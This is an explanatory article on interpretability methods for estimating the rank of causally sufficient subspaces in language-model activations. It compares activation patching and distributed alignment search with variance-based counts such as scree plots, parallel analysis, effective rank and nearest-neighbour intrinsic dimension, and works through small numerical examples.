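# Estimating how many dimensions a causally sufficient representation subspace needs

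## What it means for k dimensions to be causally sufficient

A transformer language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every layer, it computes a vector of d numbers for each token, called the activation, or state, at that layer and token position. The smallest GPT-2 model has d = 768, and models with seven or eight billion parameters often have d = 4,096. Each layer computes a result from the vector it receives and adds it to that vector. The running sum that passes from the first layer to the last is called the residual stream.

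A model's activations have to encode information such as which person a sentence named first, whether a statement is true, and how many characters the current line already holds. Each of these is a causal variable, a quantity in some proposed account of how the model reaches its output. A common conjecture is that a model stores such a variable in a linear subspace, the part of activation space spanned by a few directions. *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (Guerner, Liu and colleagues, 2023) examines the strong form of this conjecture, that one subspace holds all the information about a concept.

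A subspace of rank k can be represented by a matrix P whose columns are k orthogonal unit vectors that span it. For any activation h, the k numbers Pᵀh are its coordinates inside the subspace. The projection PPᵀh is the part of h that lies in the subspace, and h − PPᵀh is the rest. The smallest k for which the subspace still carries the variable determines how much of the activation an edit or a monitor must cover.

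### Copying part of one run into another

The usual test needs two runs of the same model. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates it with landmarks. The model first runs on "The Louvre is in", and the researcher saves an activation. The model then runs on "The Colosseum is in", and the researcher replaces the activation at the same place with the saved one. If the answer moves from Rome towards Paris, the saved activation carried information about the landmark. The Colosseum prompt is the base, the input whose run is edited, and the Louvre prompt is the source.

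A subspace interchange copies only part of the activation. With h_b for the base activation and h_s for the source activation, it replaces h_b by

h_b + PPᵀ(h_s − h_b).

The edited activation matches the source activation inside the subspace and the base activation outside it. The model then computes its remaining layers as usual. The edit changes nothing when k = 0 and copies the whole source activation when k = d.

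*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) gives a small example of why to use arbitrary directions even though single neurons would be simpler. A network with two hidden neurons decides whether two inputs are both true, but its weights first rotate the pair of inputs by 20°. The network is right on every input, yet copying one neuron from a source run gives the wrong answer, because each neuron holds a mixture of the two inputs. Undoing the rotation, copying one coordinate and rotating back gives the right answer. The same paper introduced distributed alignment search (DAS), which finds P by gradient descent while the model's weights stay frozen.

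The score for such experiments is interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of base and source pairs for which the edited run gives the output that the causal variable predicts. If the variable is the landmark's city, the prediction for the pair above is Paris. Each pair either passes or fails, so the margin by which Paris beats the other outputs doesn't affect IIA.

A raw IIA is hard to interpret without a reference. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) uses whole-state patching, which copies the entire source activation at the same site. This involves no training, so its effect is what the model transmits through that site, which can be well short of the full difference between the two inputs. In one example, on the small model Qwen2.5-0.5B, two versions of a movie review differ in an adjective and a verb. At layer 2, copying the activation of just one of these words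 has only about half the effect of copying the entire layer, since the other word keeps its base activation. A subspace at the adjective should not be expected to move the answer further than patching the whole activation there does.

The sufficient rank is then the smallest k for which some subspace reaches a stated fraction τ of the whole-state score:

r = min { k : IIA(P) ≥ τ · IIA(whole state) for some P with k columns }.

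This definition works well when the predicted output is the source input's own answer, as it is for Tanyel and Ayvaz. If the site also holds a second variable that should keep its base value, whole-state patching overwrites that variable too, so patching only a good subspace can legitimately outperform it.

### Four values in a plane

Suppose a toy model's activation has two coordinates and stores one of four values: east at (1, 0), north at (0, 1), west at (−1, 0) and south at (0, −1). The model outputs the value nearest to its activation, and an interchange succeeds when that output is the source's value. Replacing both coordinates with the source's turns h_b into h_s, so the interchange succeeds on all 12 ordered pairs of different values.

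If we now copy a single direction, at 10° from the east–west axis, P is the column (0.985, 0.174). When the base is east and the source is south, their coordinates along this direction are 0.985 and −0.174. The edit moves the activation by −1.159 along P, from (1, 0) to (−0.14, −0.20). South is now narrowly the nearest value, so the swap counts as a success. The full list follows.

| Base | Source | Edited activation | Output | Success |
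|---|---|---|---|---|
| east | west | (−0.94, −0.34) | west | yes |
| west | east | (0.94, 0.34) | east | yes |
| north | south | (−0.34, 0.94) | north | no |
| south | north | (0.34, −0.94) | south | no |
| east | south | (−0.14, −0.20) | south | yes |
| south | east | (1.14, −0.80) | east | yes |
| west | north | (0.14, 0.20) | north | yes |
| north | west | (−1.14, 0.80) | west | yes |
| east | north | (0.20, −0.14) | east | no |
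| north | east | (0.80, 1.14) | north | no |
| west | south | (−0.20, 0.14) | west | no |
| south | west | (−0.80, −1.14) | south | no |

Six swaps succeed. The direction nearly lines up with the east-west axis, so swaps between east and west succeed, while swaps between north and south fail because the edit barely changes the coordinate that distinguishes them. For neighbouring values, the result depends on the tilt. At +10°, swaps between east and south and between west and north succeed, and the other four fail. At −10°, these results are reversed.

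No single direction does better than six. At an angle θ, the swap from east to west lands at −(cos 2θ, sin 2θ), which is nearest to west only while θ stays below 22.5°. Between 22.5° and 67.5° both opposite pairs fail and four successes remain. Past 67.5° the direction is within 22.5° of the north–south axis and the total returns to six. Exactly on an axis, all eight swaps between neighbours end in ties. So the best IIA is 0.5 at rank one and 1.0 at rank two, and the sufficient rank is two for any τ above one half. (With only east and west among the prompts, one direction would have been enough.)

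### A rank for one variable, at one site, on one set of prompts

The choice of τ also changes the answer in real models. In *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) studied how a model keeps an object's real colour apart from its colour in a painting, a belief or a hypothetical. On Qwen2.5-3B, they trained subspaces to switch the output to the colour in the painting. On held-out items, a rank-1 subspace did so in 88.3% of cases, rank 2 in 96.7% and rank 4 in all of them. A threshold of 85% therefore gives one dimension, 95% gives two and 100% gives four. However, the rank-1 score ranged from 88% to 100% over three training seeds, so a 95% threshold can give one or two dimensions depending on the seed. A random direction scored 58.3%, so the useful range of thresholds starts well above zero.

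The number of dimensions needed also depends on the prompts. When Steele and colleagues tested whether one subspace could control several kinds of context at once, rank 2 no longer did as well as higher ranks on Qwen2.5-3B or Pythia-2.8b, and they put the rank needed near four. On Falcon3-3B, rank 2 still did as well as higher ranks. This dependence follows from the definition of IIA. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) defines it as an average over a probability distribution of interventions, so changing the distribution can change the average.

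The variable itself also needs a precise definition. Steele and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-3B a rule that sends blue and green objects to Anna and red and brown ones to Ben. A subspace trained to change the colour the model reports did so every time but never changed the recipient. A subspace trained to change the recipient did so every time and also changed the reported colour in 32% of cases. Both outputs depend on the same colour word, but "the dimension of the colour" has no single meaning here until someone specifies which output counts.

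The choice of layer matters as much as the number of dimensions. Geiger, Wu and colleagues trained a three-layer network to decide whether two pairs of objects are either both equal or both unequal. They looked for two intermediate variables, "the left pair is equal" and "the right pair is equal". In a network with 16 neurons per layer, widening the swapped subspace from 1 to 8 dimensions raised IIA at the first layer from 0.88 to 1.00. At the third layer, IIA stayed at chance (0.50) for every subspace size. When they looked instead for the identity of the first object, IIA was about 0.5 even at the first layer.

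Token position has a similar effect. In companion work that Steele and colleagues describe, a subspace at the token holding the value works almost equally well for questions about a character's belief and questions about reality, but at the query token the two kinds of question rely on largely separate subspaces. A count at one position is therefore weak evidence of the count at the other.

Sometimes a search finds no causally sufficient subspace of reasonable size. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) reports a search for the carry digit in multi-digit arithmetic. The subspace size was not fixed in advance, and the search ended with about half of the 4,096 dimensions. Swapping that half produced the exact predicted answer on one of 64 held-out pairs (1.6%) for one version of the model and eight of 64 (12.5%) for another. Even a subspace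 of 2,000 dimensions can fail if the variable is not present in a form that a linear swap can move, or if the training used in the search failed to find it.

### Four counts that often pass for one

A representation may be called "low-dimensional" based on any of four counts: how many directions the activations vary in, how many are needed to decode the variable it represents, how many suffice to change that variable, or how many the model uses. *The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measures several of these counts for one variable, whether an answer to a factual question is correct.

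To measure variation, they estimated intrinsic dimension, the number of coordinates needed locally to describe the set on which activations lie. It was 8 to 12 at the layer where correctness was easiest to read. This estimate pools correct and incorrect answers and doesn't use the labels, so it reflects variation in topic, wording and everything else that differs between prompts.

For decoding, Cho and colleagues projected the activations onto the few directions that covary most with correctness and trained a classifier there. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer ranks above a randomly chosen incorrect one. Across 11 models, performance peaked at 2 to 8 dimensions and then fell. On GPT-2, AUC was 0.718 with one dimension, 0.758 with three and 0.621 with 32. They attribute the fall to extra directions that add noise when labels are limited. On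 this explanation, the peak depends partly on the classifier's training set. The gain over a single dimension is also small.

They ran DAS at several ranks on five of the models to count the directions that suffice to change the variable, and performance peaked at ranks of one to five. They rightly argue that neither steering along a direction nor erasing it can bound the rank. But their DAS score is again an AUC for predicted correctness, and they report the best rank instead of the smallest adequate one, so the figure is not quite a sufficient rank in the sense above.

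There is no count of the directions the model uses. Removing one direction reduced detection of correctness to chance, but for a variable with two values, removing one direction is always enough in theory to do this. The result would therefore look the same whether the model used one dimension or eight.

In the four-value model, one dimension is enough to decode the value, but changing it reliably takes two. Along the 10° direction, the four values have the coordinates 0.98 (east), 0.17 (north), −0.17 (south) and −0.98 (west). Because these are all different, the coordinate always identifies the value, yet swapping it works only half the time. If we add a third coordinate that tracks sentence length and doesn't affect the output, the activations vary in three dimensions, but decoding still takes one and changing the value still takes two.

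Decoding can also pick up directions the model never uses for the variable. In an example from Guerner and colleagues, a language uses the verb "go" only in the singular and "walk" only in the plural. Grammatical number can then be decoded from the directions that encode which verb it is, even though the model encodes number in other directions. Removing all information about number would therefore also remove the verb's identity.

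An edit can also change the output through a route that ordinary inputs do not take. Tanyel and Ayvaz describe a two-dimensional case where the input affects only the first coordinate of the activation and the output depends only on the second. Copying the whole activation doesn't change the output. Copying only the direction halfway between the two axes changes the output by half a unit, because it adds half of the input's change to the second coordinate. Without the whole-activation copy as a reference, that direction would be classified as causal.

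The same caution applies to behaviour in general. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) studies subspaces for the language a model writes in. It checks separately whether a subspace tracks language, whether language can still be decoded after the subspace is removed, and what happens to the answers. Editing the subspace could raise accuracy on multilingual problems by pushing the model into English or Chinese. The edit with the highest accuracy did worse when answers also had to be in the language of the problem.

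### Sufficient, necessary, and one among several

A subspace is sufficient if copying it changes the output as predicted. It is necessary if the behaviour breaks when the subspace is removed or overwritten. Heimersheim and Nanda use two small circuits to show that neither property implies the other. In the first, a component C switches on when A or B is on. If everything starts off, switching on A alone switches on C. If everything starts on, switching off A alone changes nothing, because B keeps C on. A is therefore sufficient but not necessary. In the second circuit, C needs both A and B, so each is necessary but not sufficient: switching off either one switches off C, while switching on only one leaves C off.

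In the "or" circuit, an interchange that copies A succeeds when the source is on and the base is off, but fails when the two are swapped. A test set that includes every pair in both orders, as the main one in Tanyel and Ayvaz does, would therefore give an IIA of one half, which reveals the redundancy. If every pair in the test set had the base off and the source on, A would appear perfectly sufficient.

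Redundancy also misleads in the other direction, by hiding real causes. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) argues that when several causes would each produce an effect alone, tests that remove one cause at a time miss them. Heimersheim and Nanda describe backup attention heads in transformers, which take over part of a task when a researcher disables the usual heads. The recovery is partial, about 70% in one study they cite, so the test still detects the disabled heads but understates their effect.

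Careful studies therefore run the two tests separately. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) studies how a model places line breaks in text. Replacing the activations' component in a six-dimensional subspace was sufficient to change where the model broke the line. In a separate experiment, deleting the character-count subspace had a large effect only where the next token was a line break. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) tests efficacy by adding a multiple of a direction to the activation, and necessity by projecting the same direction out.

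More than one subspace can pass both tests. In the four-value model, the directions at 5° and 20° succeed on the same six pairs, so their scores are the same and we can't use them to prefer either direction. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that evidence from interventions narrows the possibilities to a class of explanations that fit equally well, but cannot select one within the class. Two groups can therefore report different subspaces of the same rank for the same variable, and both can be right that theirs is sufficient.

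Guerner and colleagues use a stricter definition. For a subspace to be *the* subspace of a concept, it must contain all the information about the concept and nothing else, no information about the concept can remain outside it, and removing it must leave other information intact. A successful interchange does not show that the subspace contains nothing else, because a 20-dimensional subspace can pass even if most of its directions carry unrelated information. This is why it is useful to find the smallest k that works.

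If a subspace of rank k reaches the threshold, k dimensions are enough on those prompts. But if the search finds no such subspace of rank k − 1, one may still exist that gradient descent missed. The measured rank is therefore an upper bound on the smallest sufficient rank.

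## Scree plots, variance cutoffs and effective rank

Finding a sufficient rank by intervention requires training a subspace for every candidate k. Counting the directions in which a set of activations varies takes less compute because it requires only one matrix decomposition, but this estimate doesn't test how the model uses those directions.

### From activations to a spectrum

Suppose a researcher runs a model on n prompts and records the activation at the same layer and token position each time. These vectors form the rows of a matrix with n rows and d columns. Centring subtracts each column's mean over the prompts, which leaves a matrix X of differences from the average activation. The covariance matrix is

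S = XᵀX / n.

The diagonal of the covariance matrix S holds the variance of each coordinate, and the other entries hold the covariances between pairs of coordinates. The eigenvectors of S are orthogonal directions called principal components, and each eigenvalue is the variance of the activations along its eigenvector. The eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂, …, sorted from largest to smallest, form the variance spectrum. They add up to the total variance, and at most n − 1 of them can be above zero when S is computed from n centred activation vectors.

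Some studies take their rows from every token of one passage instead of from separate prompts, so their spectrum describes variation within a text. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025) points out that there are also two ways to centre the data. Subtracting each coordinate's mean over the inputs isolates what changes from input to input. Subtracting each vector's own mean over its coordinates gives a different matrix and usually a different dimension. The mean over inputs is the one to subtract when studying how a model stores a variable.

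Some researchers also standardise, dividing each column by its standard deviation so that every coordinate has variance 1. This stops a few large coordinates from dominating the spectrum, but it makes the result depend on the choice of axes in activation space.

### Elbows and percentages

A scree plot shows the eigenvalues in order, from largest to smallest. The psychologist Raymond Cattell proposed in 1966 to look for the elbow, the point where a steep drop gives way to a nearly flat tail, and to keep the components before it. (Scree is the loose rock at the foot of a cliff.) Two people can see different elbows in the same plot, so Raîche, Walls and colleagues, in *Non-Graphical Solutions for Cattell's Scree Test*, turned the judgement into formulas. One of them, the acceleration factor, measures how sharply the curve bends at position i:

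λᵢ₊₁ − 2λᵢ + λᵢ₋₁.

The scree plot rule keeps the components before the sharpest bend. For the eigenvalues 6, 3, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the bend is 0.5 at the second eigenvalue, 2.3 at the third and 0.1 at the fourth, so the rule keeps two components.

Their other formula draws a straight line through the last eigenvalue and the one just after position i, extends it back to i, and keeps component i if its eigenvalue is on or above the line. In the example, the line gives 0.4 for the third component, whose eigenvalue is 0.5, so this test alone would keep three components. Raîche and colleagues therefore also require a minimum eigenvalue. One option is Kaiser's rule, which for standardised data sets the minimum at 1, the average. The average in the example is 2, and using that as the minimum brings the count back to two.

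A cumulative-variance threshold avoids elbows altogether. It keeps the smallest number of components r for which

(λ₁ + … + λᵣ) / (λ₁ + … + λ_d) ≥ η,

where η is a share such as 95%. The running totals for the example are 60%, 90%, 95%, 98% and 100%. A 90% threshold therefore gives two dimensions, 95% gives three and 98% gives four. The data give no reason to prefer one of these thresholds, and the number doubles between the lowest and the highest. Real activations have thousands of dimensions and can have a long tail of small eigenvalues, so the choice can matter much more there.

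### Comparing the spectrum with noise

Even columns of unrelated random numbers produce unequal eigenvalues in a finite sample, so a scree plot of pure noise also slopes downwards. Parallel analysis, which John Horn introduced in 1965, compares each eigenvalue with its counterpart in random data of the same shape. A common variant shuffles each column of X independently, which preserves the column's values but breaks any dependence between columns. After many shuffles, the researcher keeps the leading component if its eigenvalue exceeds, say, the 95th percentile of the largest eigenvalue across shuffles. The researcher then compares the second eigenvalue with the second largest from each shuffle, and so on, stopping at the first component that fails.

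Raîche and colleagues tested such rules on simulated data with three or six true components among 36 or 72 variables. On average, Kaiser's rule kept between 2 and 20 components too many, and the acceleration factor kept two or three too few. Parallel analysis with the median as its cutoff was never off by more than two on average. It found the exact number in only 21% to 35% of data sets when the components were weak, and in 66% to 88% when they were strong. A method that fits regression lines to the scree plot had the smallest and least variable errors, but it is valid only for three or more components, so it is unsuitable for a variable that may occupy only one or two dimensions.

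Random-matrix theory replaces the shuffling with a formula. Suppose the entries of X are independent noise with variance σ². The true variance is then σ² in every direction, but the sample eigenvalues still spread out. According to the Marchenko–Pastur law, when n and d are both large, the largest of them lies close to

σ² (1 + √(d/n))².

When there are as many prompts as dimensions, this upper edge is 4σ², four times the true variance. An eigenvalue clearly above the edge is unlikely to come from this kind of noise. Kritchman and Nadler (2008) build on this idea by testing at each step whether the kth largest eigenvalue could have come from noise.

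Gavish and Donoho (2013), in *The Optimal Hard Threshold for Singular Values is 4/sqrt(3)*, instead consider which components to keep to reconstruct a low-rank matrix from a noisy copy with the smallest squared error. They use the singular values of the data matrix, which equal √(nλ) for each eigenvalue λ of S. For a square matrix, the noise edge is at 2√n σ, and they note that the elbow of a scree plot is at about this edge. The best cutoff is higher, at (4/√3)√n σ, or about 2.309√n σ. If σ is unknown, the cutoff is 2.858 times the median singular value. The constants are different for non-square matrices.

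Their example is a 100-by-100 matrix with two true components of size 1.7 and 2.5, scaled so that the noise edge is at 2. Noise moves a component of size x to about x + 1/x, which gives 2.29 and 2.90. Both values are above the edge, so the elbow correctly suggests two components. But 2.29 is just below the optimal cutoff of 2.31. The estimated direction of the weaker component is so inaccurate that including that component would make the reconstruction worse. The rule therefore counts only the components that improve the reconstruction, which can be fewer than the number of true components.

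All these formulas assume white noise, meaning noise that is independent across entries and equally strong in every direction. A transformer's activations contain no such noise, since running the same prompt twice gives the same activation apart from rounding. In a study of one variable, the "noise" is everything else about the text, such as topic, length and syntax. This variation is highly structured, so a noise test can keep many components. In *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations* (Karasan, 2026), parallel analysis kept a median of 39 components for single passages of at most 192 tokens, which is hard to interpret as the dimension of any particular variable.

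### Effective rank and participation ratio

Two other measures do without a cutoff. Write pᵢ = λᵢ / (λ₁ + … + λ_d) for the share of variance along component i. Then

participation ratio = (Σ λᵢ)² / Σ λᵢ² = 1 / Σ pᵢ²,

effective rank = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ).

If D eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, both formulas give exactly D. For an uneven spectrum, they give a value between 1 and the number of nonzero eigenvalues. Del Giudice (2020) describes this value as the equivalent number of orthogonal dimensions with equal variance. Adding a tiny eigenvalue raises the ordinary rank by one but barely changes the result of either formula.

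In the example, the squared eigenvalues add up to 45.38, so the participation ratio is 100 / 45.38, or about 2.2. The entropy of the shares 0.6, 0.3, 0.05, 0.03 and 0.02 is about 1.00, and its exponential gives an effective rank of about 2.7. The participation ratio never exceeds the effective rank, because squaring gives more weight to the leading components.

The effective rank comes from signal processing. Roy and Vetterli, in *The Effective Rank*, wanted to adjust parameters until a matrix lost rank, but the ordinary rank is an integer and so gives an optimiser no useful gradient. They proved that the effective rank lies between 1 and the ordinary rank, and equals the ordinary rank only when all nonzero singular values are equal.

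Their definition uses the singular values of whatever matrix one supplies, which makes it easy to compare numbers that aren't comparable. For the covariance matrix, the singular values are the eigenvalues 6, 3, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the effective rank is 2.7. For the centred activation matrix they are proportional to the square roots, 2.45, 1.73, 0.71, 0.55 and 0.45, and the same data have an effective rank of 4.0. A reported effective rank therefore means little until the reader knows which matrix it describes. (Some researchers compute it for the Jacobian of the model's output, which is a different measurement altogether.)

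### A large direction that the model ignores

Adding a sixth direction with a variance of 90 to the example lowers every count, even though the activations then vary in one more direction. The sixth direction might track the length of the prompt.

| Rule | 6, 3, 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | With 90 added |
|---|---|---|
| 90% of variance | 2 | 1 |
| 95% of variance | 3 | 2 |
| 98% of variance | 4 | 3 |
| Sharpest bend | 2 | 1 |
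| Above the average eigenvalue | 2 | 1 |
| Participation ratio | 2.2 | 1.2 |
| Effective rank | 2.7 | 1.5 |

Each of these rules uses shares or relative sizes, so one very large eigenvalue makes the others look negligible. Skipping the centring step can produce such an eigenvalue. If the average activation has a squared length of 90 and is orthogonal to the other five directions, the uncentred calculation gives exactly the right-hand column.

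In the four-value model from the previous section, each of the two coordinates that hold the value has a variance of 0.5. If the extra coordinate for sentence length has a variance of 9, it accounts for 90% of the total, so a 90% threshold gives one dimension. The participation ratio is 1.2. But copying the leading component from one run to another does not change the output in any of the 12 swaps, because that component contains no information about the value.

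No threshold recovers the right plane here. A threshold of 90% or less keeps only sentence length, and one above 95% keeps all three directions. Thresholds in between keep sentence length plus an arbitrary direction from the plane, because the plane's two eigenvalues are equal. The sufficient rank is two however much sentence length varies.

If a model uses only one of 40 high-variance directions for a variable, every measure above will instead be far too high. A variance count is therefore neither an upper nor a lower bound on the sufficient rank.

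### Too few prompts

Even as a description of variance, a spectrum depends on the number of prompts. Chun and colleagues worked out this dependence for the participation ratio. When a researcher records all d coordinates, as is normal for a language model, their approximation reduces to

1 / measured ratio ≈ 1 / true ratio + 1 / n.

If the true ratio is 50, a study with 50 prompts will measure about 25, one with 100 prompts about 33, and one with 500 prompts about 45. The full formula has another term of the same form for the number of recorded neurons. This term matters in neuroscience because electrodes reach only a small part of the brain. The approximation assumes large numbers and activation vectors of roughly equal length.

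The bias comes from counting pairs of a prompt with itself. Suppose every centred activation has length 1. The participation ratio is then one over the average squared inner product between two activations. For two independently chosen prompts, the squared inner product averages 1 / (true ratio). But the usual calculation averages over all n² pairs of the n prompts, including n self-pairs, whose inner product is exactly 1. These add about 1/n to the average and so lower the measured ratio.

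The correction omits the self-pairs. Chun and colleagues do the same for the terms that come from centring, some of which involve four prompts, so their estimator needs at least four prompts. This makes the numerator and the denominator unbiased. The ratio of the two still has a slight bias, which the simulations suggest is negligible unless the sample is very small.

They also tried the estimator on a Llama 3 base model with 4,096-dimensional activations, using the last token of each of 483 sentences in nine languages. As they reduced the number of sentences, the uncorrected estimate fell while the corrected one stayed nearly level. Correcting only for the number of neurons made no difference, as expected when all of them can be recorded. With a tenth of the sentences, the uncorrected estimate was much too low, but it still rose towards the middle layers and then fell. Comparing layers on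 one set of prompts is therefore safer than comparing two studies with different sample sizes.

This bias hardly matters for a variable with only a few dimensions, since adding 1/100 to 1/2 changes little, but it does matter when someone claims from a few dozen prompts that a model's activations as a whole are "low-dimensional".

### Rotating the coordinates

The numbers in an activation vector depend on a choice of axes that the model's behaviour doesn't determine. Rotating the whole residual stream and adjusting the neighbouring weights to compensate gives a model with the same outputs, but changes the activation matrix from X to XR, where R is the rotation. Many recent models use RMSNorm, and these allow any rotation because RMSNorm only rescales each vector by its size. LayerNorm also subtracts the mean over coordinates, so models that use it allow only rotations that leave the direction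 of that mean in place. QuaRot, a method for compressing language models, inserts rotations of this kind.

Karasan argues that a number meant to describe what a model computes should not change under such a rotation, and tests whether parallel analysis meets this standard. The experiment used five open models with at most two billion parameters, passages from three question-answering datasets and five rotations per model. In checks, the rotated models chose the same output tokens as the originals, and their log-probabilities matched to within 0.0001. Yet in the median comparison, the number of components selected by parallel analysis changed for 79% of the passages.

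Most of the changes were small, with a median of two components and a maximum of 12, against typical counts of just under 40. Random shuffling doesn't explain them, because repeating the analysis with a new seed and no rotation changed only 74 of 1,200 counts. Karasan's pipeline uses the selected components to classify whether a passage contains the evidence for an answer. A rotation changed a median of 26% of these classifications, while a new seed changed none.

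Two coordinates are enough to see why. Suppose the variances along the two principal components are 9 and 1, and these components line up with the axes. The covariance matrix is then

S = [9 0; 0 1].

Shuffling a column doesn't change its variance, so the shuffled data still have variances of 9 and 1, and their largest eigenvalue is at least 9. The observed eigenvalue of 9 can't exceed it, and parallel analysis keeps no components. Now rotate the axes by 45°. The covariance matrix becomes

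S = [5 4; 4 5],

whose eigenvalues are still 9 and 1. Shuffling removes the covariance of 4 and leaves two variances of 5, so with enough data the largest shuffled eigenvalue is only slightly above 5. The observed 9 now passes easily, and parallel analysis keeps one component. In general, the average covariance matrix of the shuffled data is the diagonal of S. Rotation changes the diagonal but not the eigenvalues.

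However, this explanation doesn't fully account for the 79%. That figure comes from a pipeline that standardises the coordinates first, which makes all the variances on the diagonal equal before and after rotation. Standardising also changes the spectrum when the axes rotate, because each coordinate is divided by its own standard deviation. The shuffled reference may still differ in subtler ways, and Karasan doesn't separate the two effects. A control experiment isolated the effect of shuffling by centring the data without standardising it. The observed spectrum was then identical before and after rotation, apart from rounding, and the count still changed for 1,141 of 1,200 passages.

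Rotating the coordinates does not change any measure that uses only the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix, such as the elbow, cumulative-variance thresholds, cutoffs from random-matrix theory, the participation ratio and the effective rank, unless the coordinates are standardised first. Roy and Vetterli prove this for the effective rank. Karasan computed a score from the components that hold 90% of the variance and found that rotation changed it by less than one part in ten million. Rotation also doesn't change Chun and colleagues' correction for the number of prompts, which uses only inner products between activations. Their correction for the number of neurons does depend on the axes, because it leaves out terms that pair a coordinate with itself.

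Karasan also proves that no form of shuffling can solve the problem when all rotations are allowed, because a reference made only from the data can't keep the exact distribution of every coordinate, rotate along with the data and still remove the covariances. One can give up the exact distributions and use Gaussian noise with the same total variance, spread equally over all directions. This noise is closer to Horn's original random numbers and behaves correctly under rotation.

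A dimension count must be invariant to rotation, but that isn't sufficient. In the four-value model, the sentence-length direction has a variance of 9 and no effect on the output, however the coordinates are rotated. At some sites, other changes to the representation also leave the function intact. The value vectors inside an attention head pass only through linear maps, so one can stretch them along some directions and undo the stretch in the next weight matrix. Stretching them changes the eigenvalues and therefore every count in this section.

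### Using the answers to choose the directions

One way to deal with irrelevant variance is to ignore directions unrelated to the output. Tang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) do this in *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning*, which studies how a model infers a task from examples in its prompt. Their prompts cover 34 relations, such as countries and their capitals. Each prompt gives 12 examples of one relation, followed by a new item to complete.

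They collect the last token's activations at layer 30 of Llama-3-8B in a matrix H. A second matrix, Y, holds the model's output vector for the first token of each correct answer. From these they compute the cross-covariance

C = HᵀY / n,

and keep the smallest number of singular directions that account for 98% of the sum of its squared singular values. A direction with a large variance adds little to C if it has no linear relation to the answers, so a nuisance such as prompt length should mostly drop out.

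The 98% cutoff here applies to the sum of the squared singular values of C, so it differs from an ordinary 98% variance threshold. If Y were the same as H, those singular values would be the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix, and the rule would square them before summing. For eigenvalues of 6, 3, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the first two components hold 90% of the variance but 99% of the sum of squares. The squared rule would therefore keep two components, while the ordinary threshold would keep four.

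Tang and colleagues checked how stable the rank is. It fell from 69 to 61 as they used more data to estimate the subspace, then stayed at 61 or 62. They suggest that small samples leave noisy directions in the tail, which a threshold as high as 98% includes. The participation ratio has the opposite bias and rises with more data. When they varied the number of examples in the prompt from 2 to 12, the rank stayed between 68 and 74 with no clear trend.

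They write that this stability doesn't imply a single exact "true" rank, and that the number depends on the estimator and the 98% threshold. They do claim that the rank stays in a narrow band far below 4,096. That seems fair, although all of these runs use the same kind of task, and the number of distinct answers in the prompts also limits the rank.

Tang and colleagues also tested the selected subspace with an intervention, which a plain variance count does not include. They copied the activation's component in that subspace from a run with good examples into a run without them. On the relation task with Llama-3-8B, this raised accuracy from 40.0% to 60.5%. Copying the whole activation raised it to 65.5%, so the subspace alone gave 80% of that gain. They repeated the test on Qwen2.5-7B, and on a translation task in which the examples show whether to answer in French or Spanish.

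| Task and model | Rank chosen by the 98% rule | Share of the whole-state gain |
|---|---|---|
| Relations, Llama-3-8B | 73 of 4,096 | 80% |
| Relations, Qwen2.5-7B | 45 of 3,584 | 84% |
| French or Spanish, Llama-3-8B | 92 of 4,096 | 56% |

The same 98% rule selected subspaces with quite different effects, and the largest subspace achieved the smallest share. None of the three would meet a 90% standard for sufficiency. The directions still matter. In a test where success meant switching the model to another relation, the learned subspace succeeded in 58.8% of cases and a random subspace of the same size in 2.3%.

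The part of the activation outside the subspace can also matter. Copying all of it restored none of the lost accuracy in the main test on Llama-3-8B. But in another experiment, Tang and colleagues measured how the examples change the activation, then added only the part of that change outside the subspace to a run without examples. Accuracy was 39% with the change from one example and 58% with the change from 12.

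These interventions use the rank that the 98% rule selected, so they do not show whether 20 of the 73 directions would have worked as well, or whether adding 30 to the 73 would have matched the effect of using the whole activation.

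## Intrinsic dimension from distances between neighbours

A variance spectrum counts the straight directions along which activations vary. If a model stores a quantity along a curve, the curve can bend through many directions and spread its variance over all of them. Its intrinsic dimension is still one, because a single number gives the position along it. Researchers usually estimate intrinsic dimension from the distances between each activation and its nearest neighbours.

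### Why neighbours reveal the dimension

If points lie evenly along a line, doubling the radius of a ball around one of them doubles the number of neighbours inside it. On a sheet the number grows fourfold, and in a solid block eightfold. In m dimensions the volume of a ball of radius r is proportional to rᵐ, so the number of neighbours also grows as rᵐ if the density of points is about constant inside the ball.

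*The Changing Geometry of Grammar* (2026) states the same fact as a probability. If the radius shrinks to a fraction τ, a point from the original ball lies inside the smaller one with probability τᵐ, where m is the number of dimensions. Halving the radius keeps half the points on a line, but only about one in a thousand in ten dimensions. In high dimensions, most neighbours therefore lie near the edge of the ball, at almost equal distances from its centre.

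Levina and Bickel (2004), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Intrinsic Dimension*, built an estimator on this. Let T₁, T₂, …, T_k be the distances from an activation x to its k nearest neighbours, and take the ball of radius T_k. Each of the k − 1 closer neighbours is at a distance T for which

P(T / T_k ≤ τ) = τᵐ.

Writing τ as e⁻ˢ turns this into

P(ln(T_k / T) ≥ s) = e⁻ᵐˢ,

which is an exponential distribution with mean 1/m. The average of the k − 1 logarithms therefore estimates 1/m, and its inverse estimates m:

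m̂(x) = [ (1/(k − 1)) Σⱼ ln(T_k / Tⱼ) ]⁻¹, with j running from 1 to k − 1.

The density of the points has dropped out, because only ratios of distances remain.

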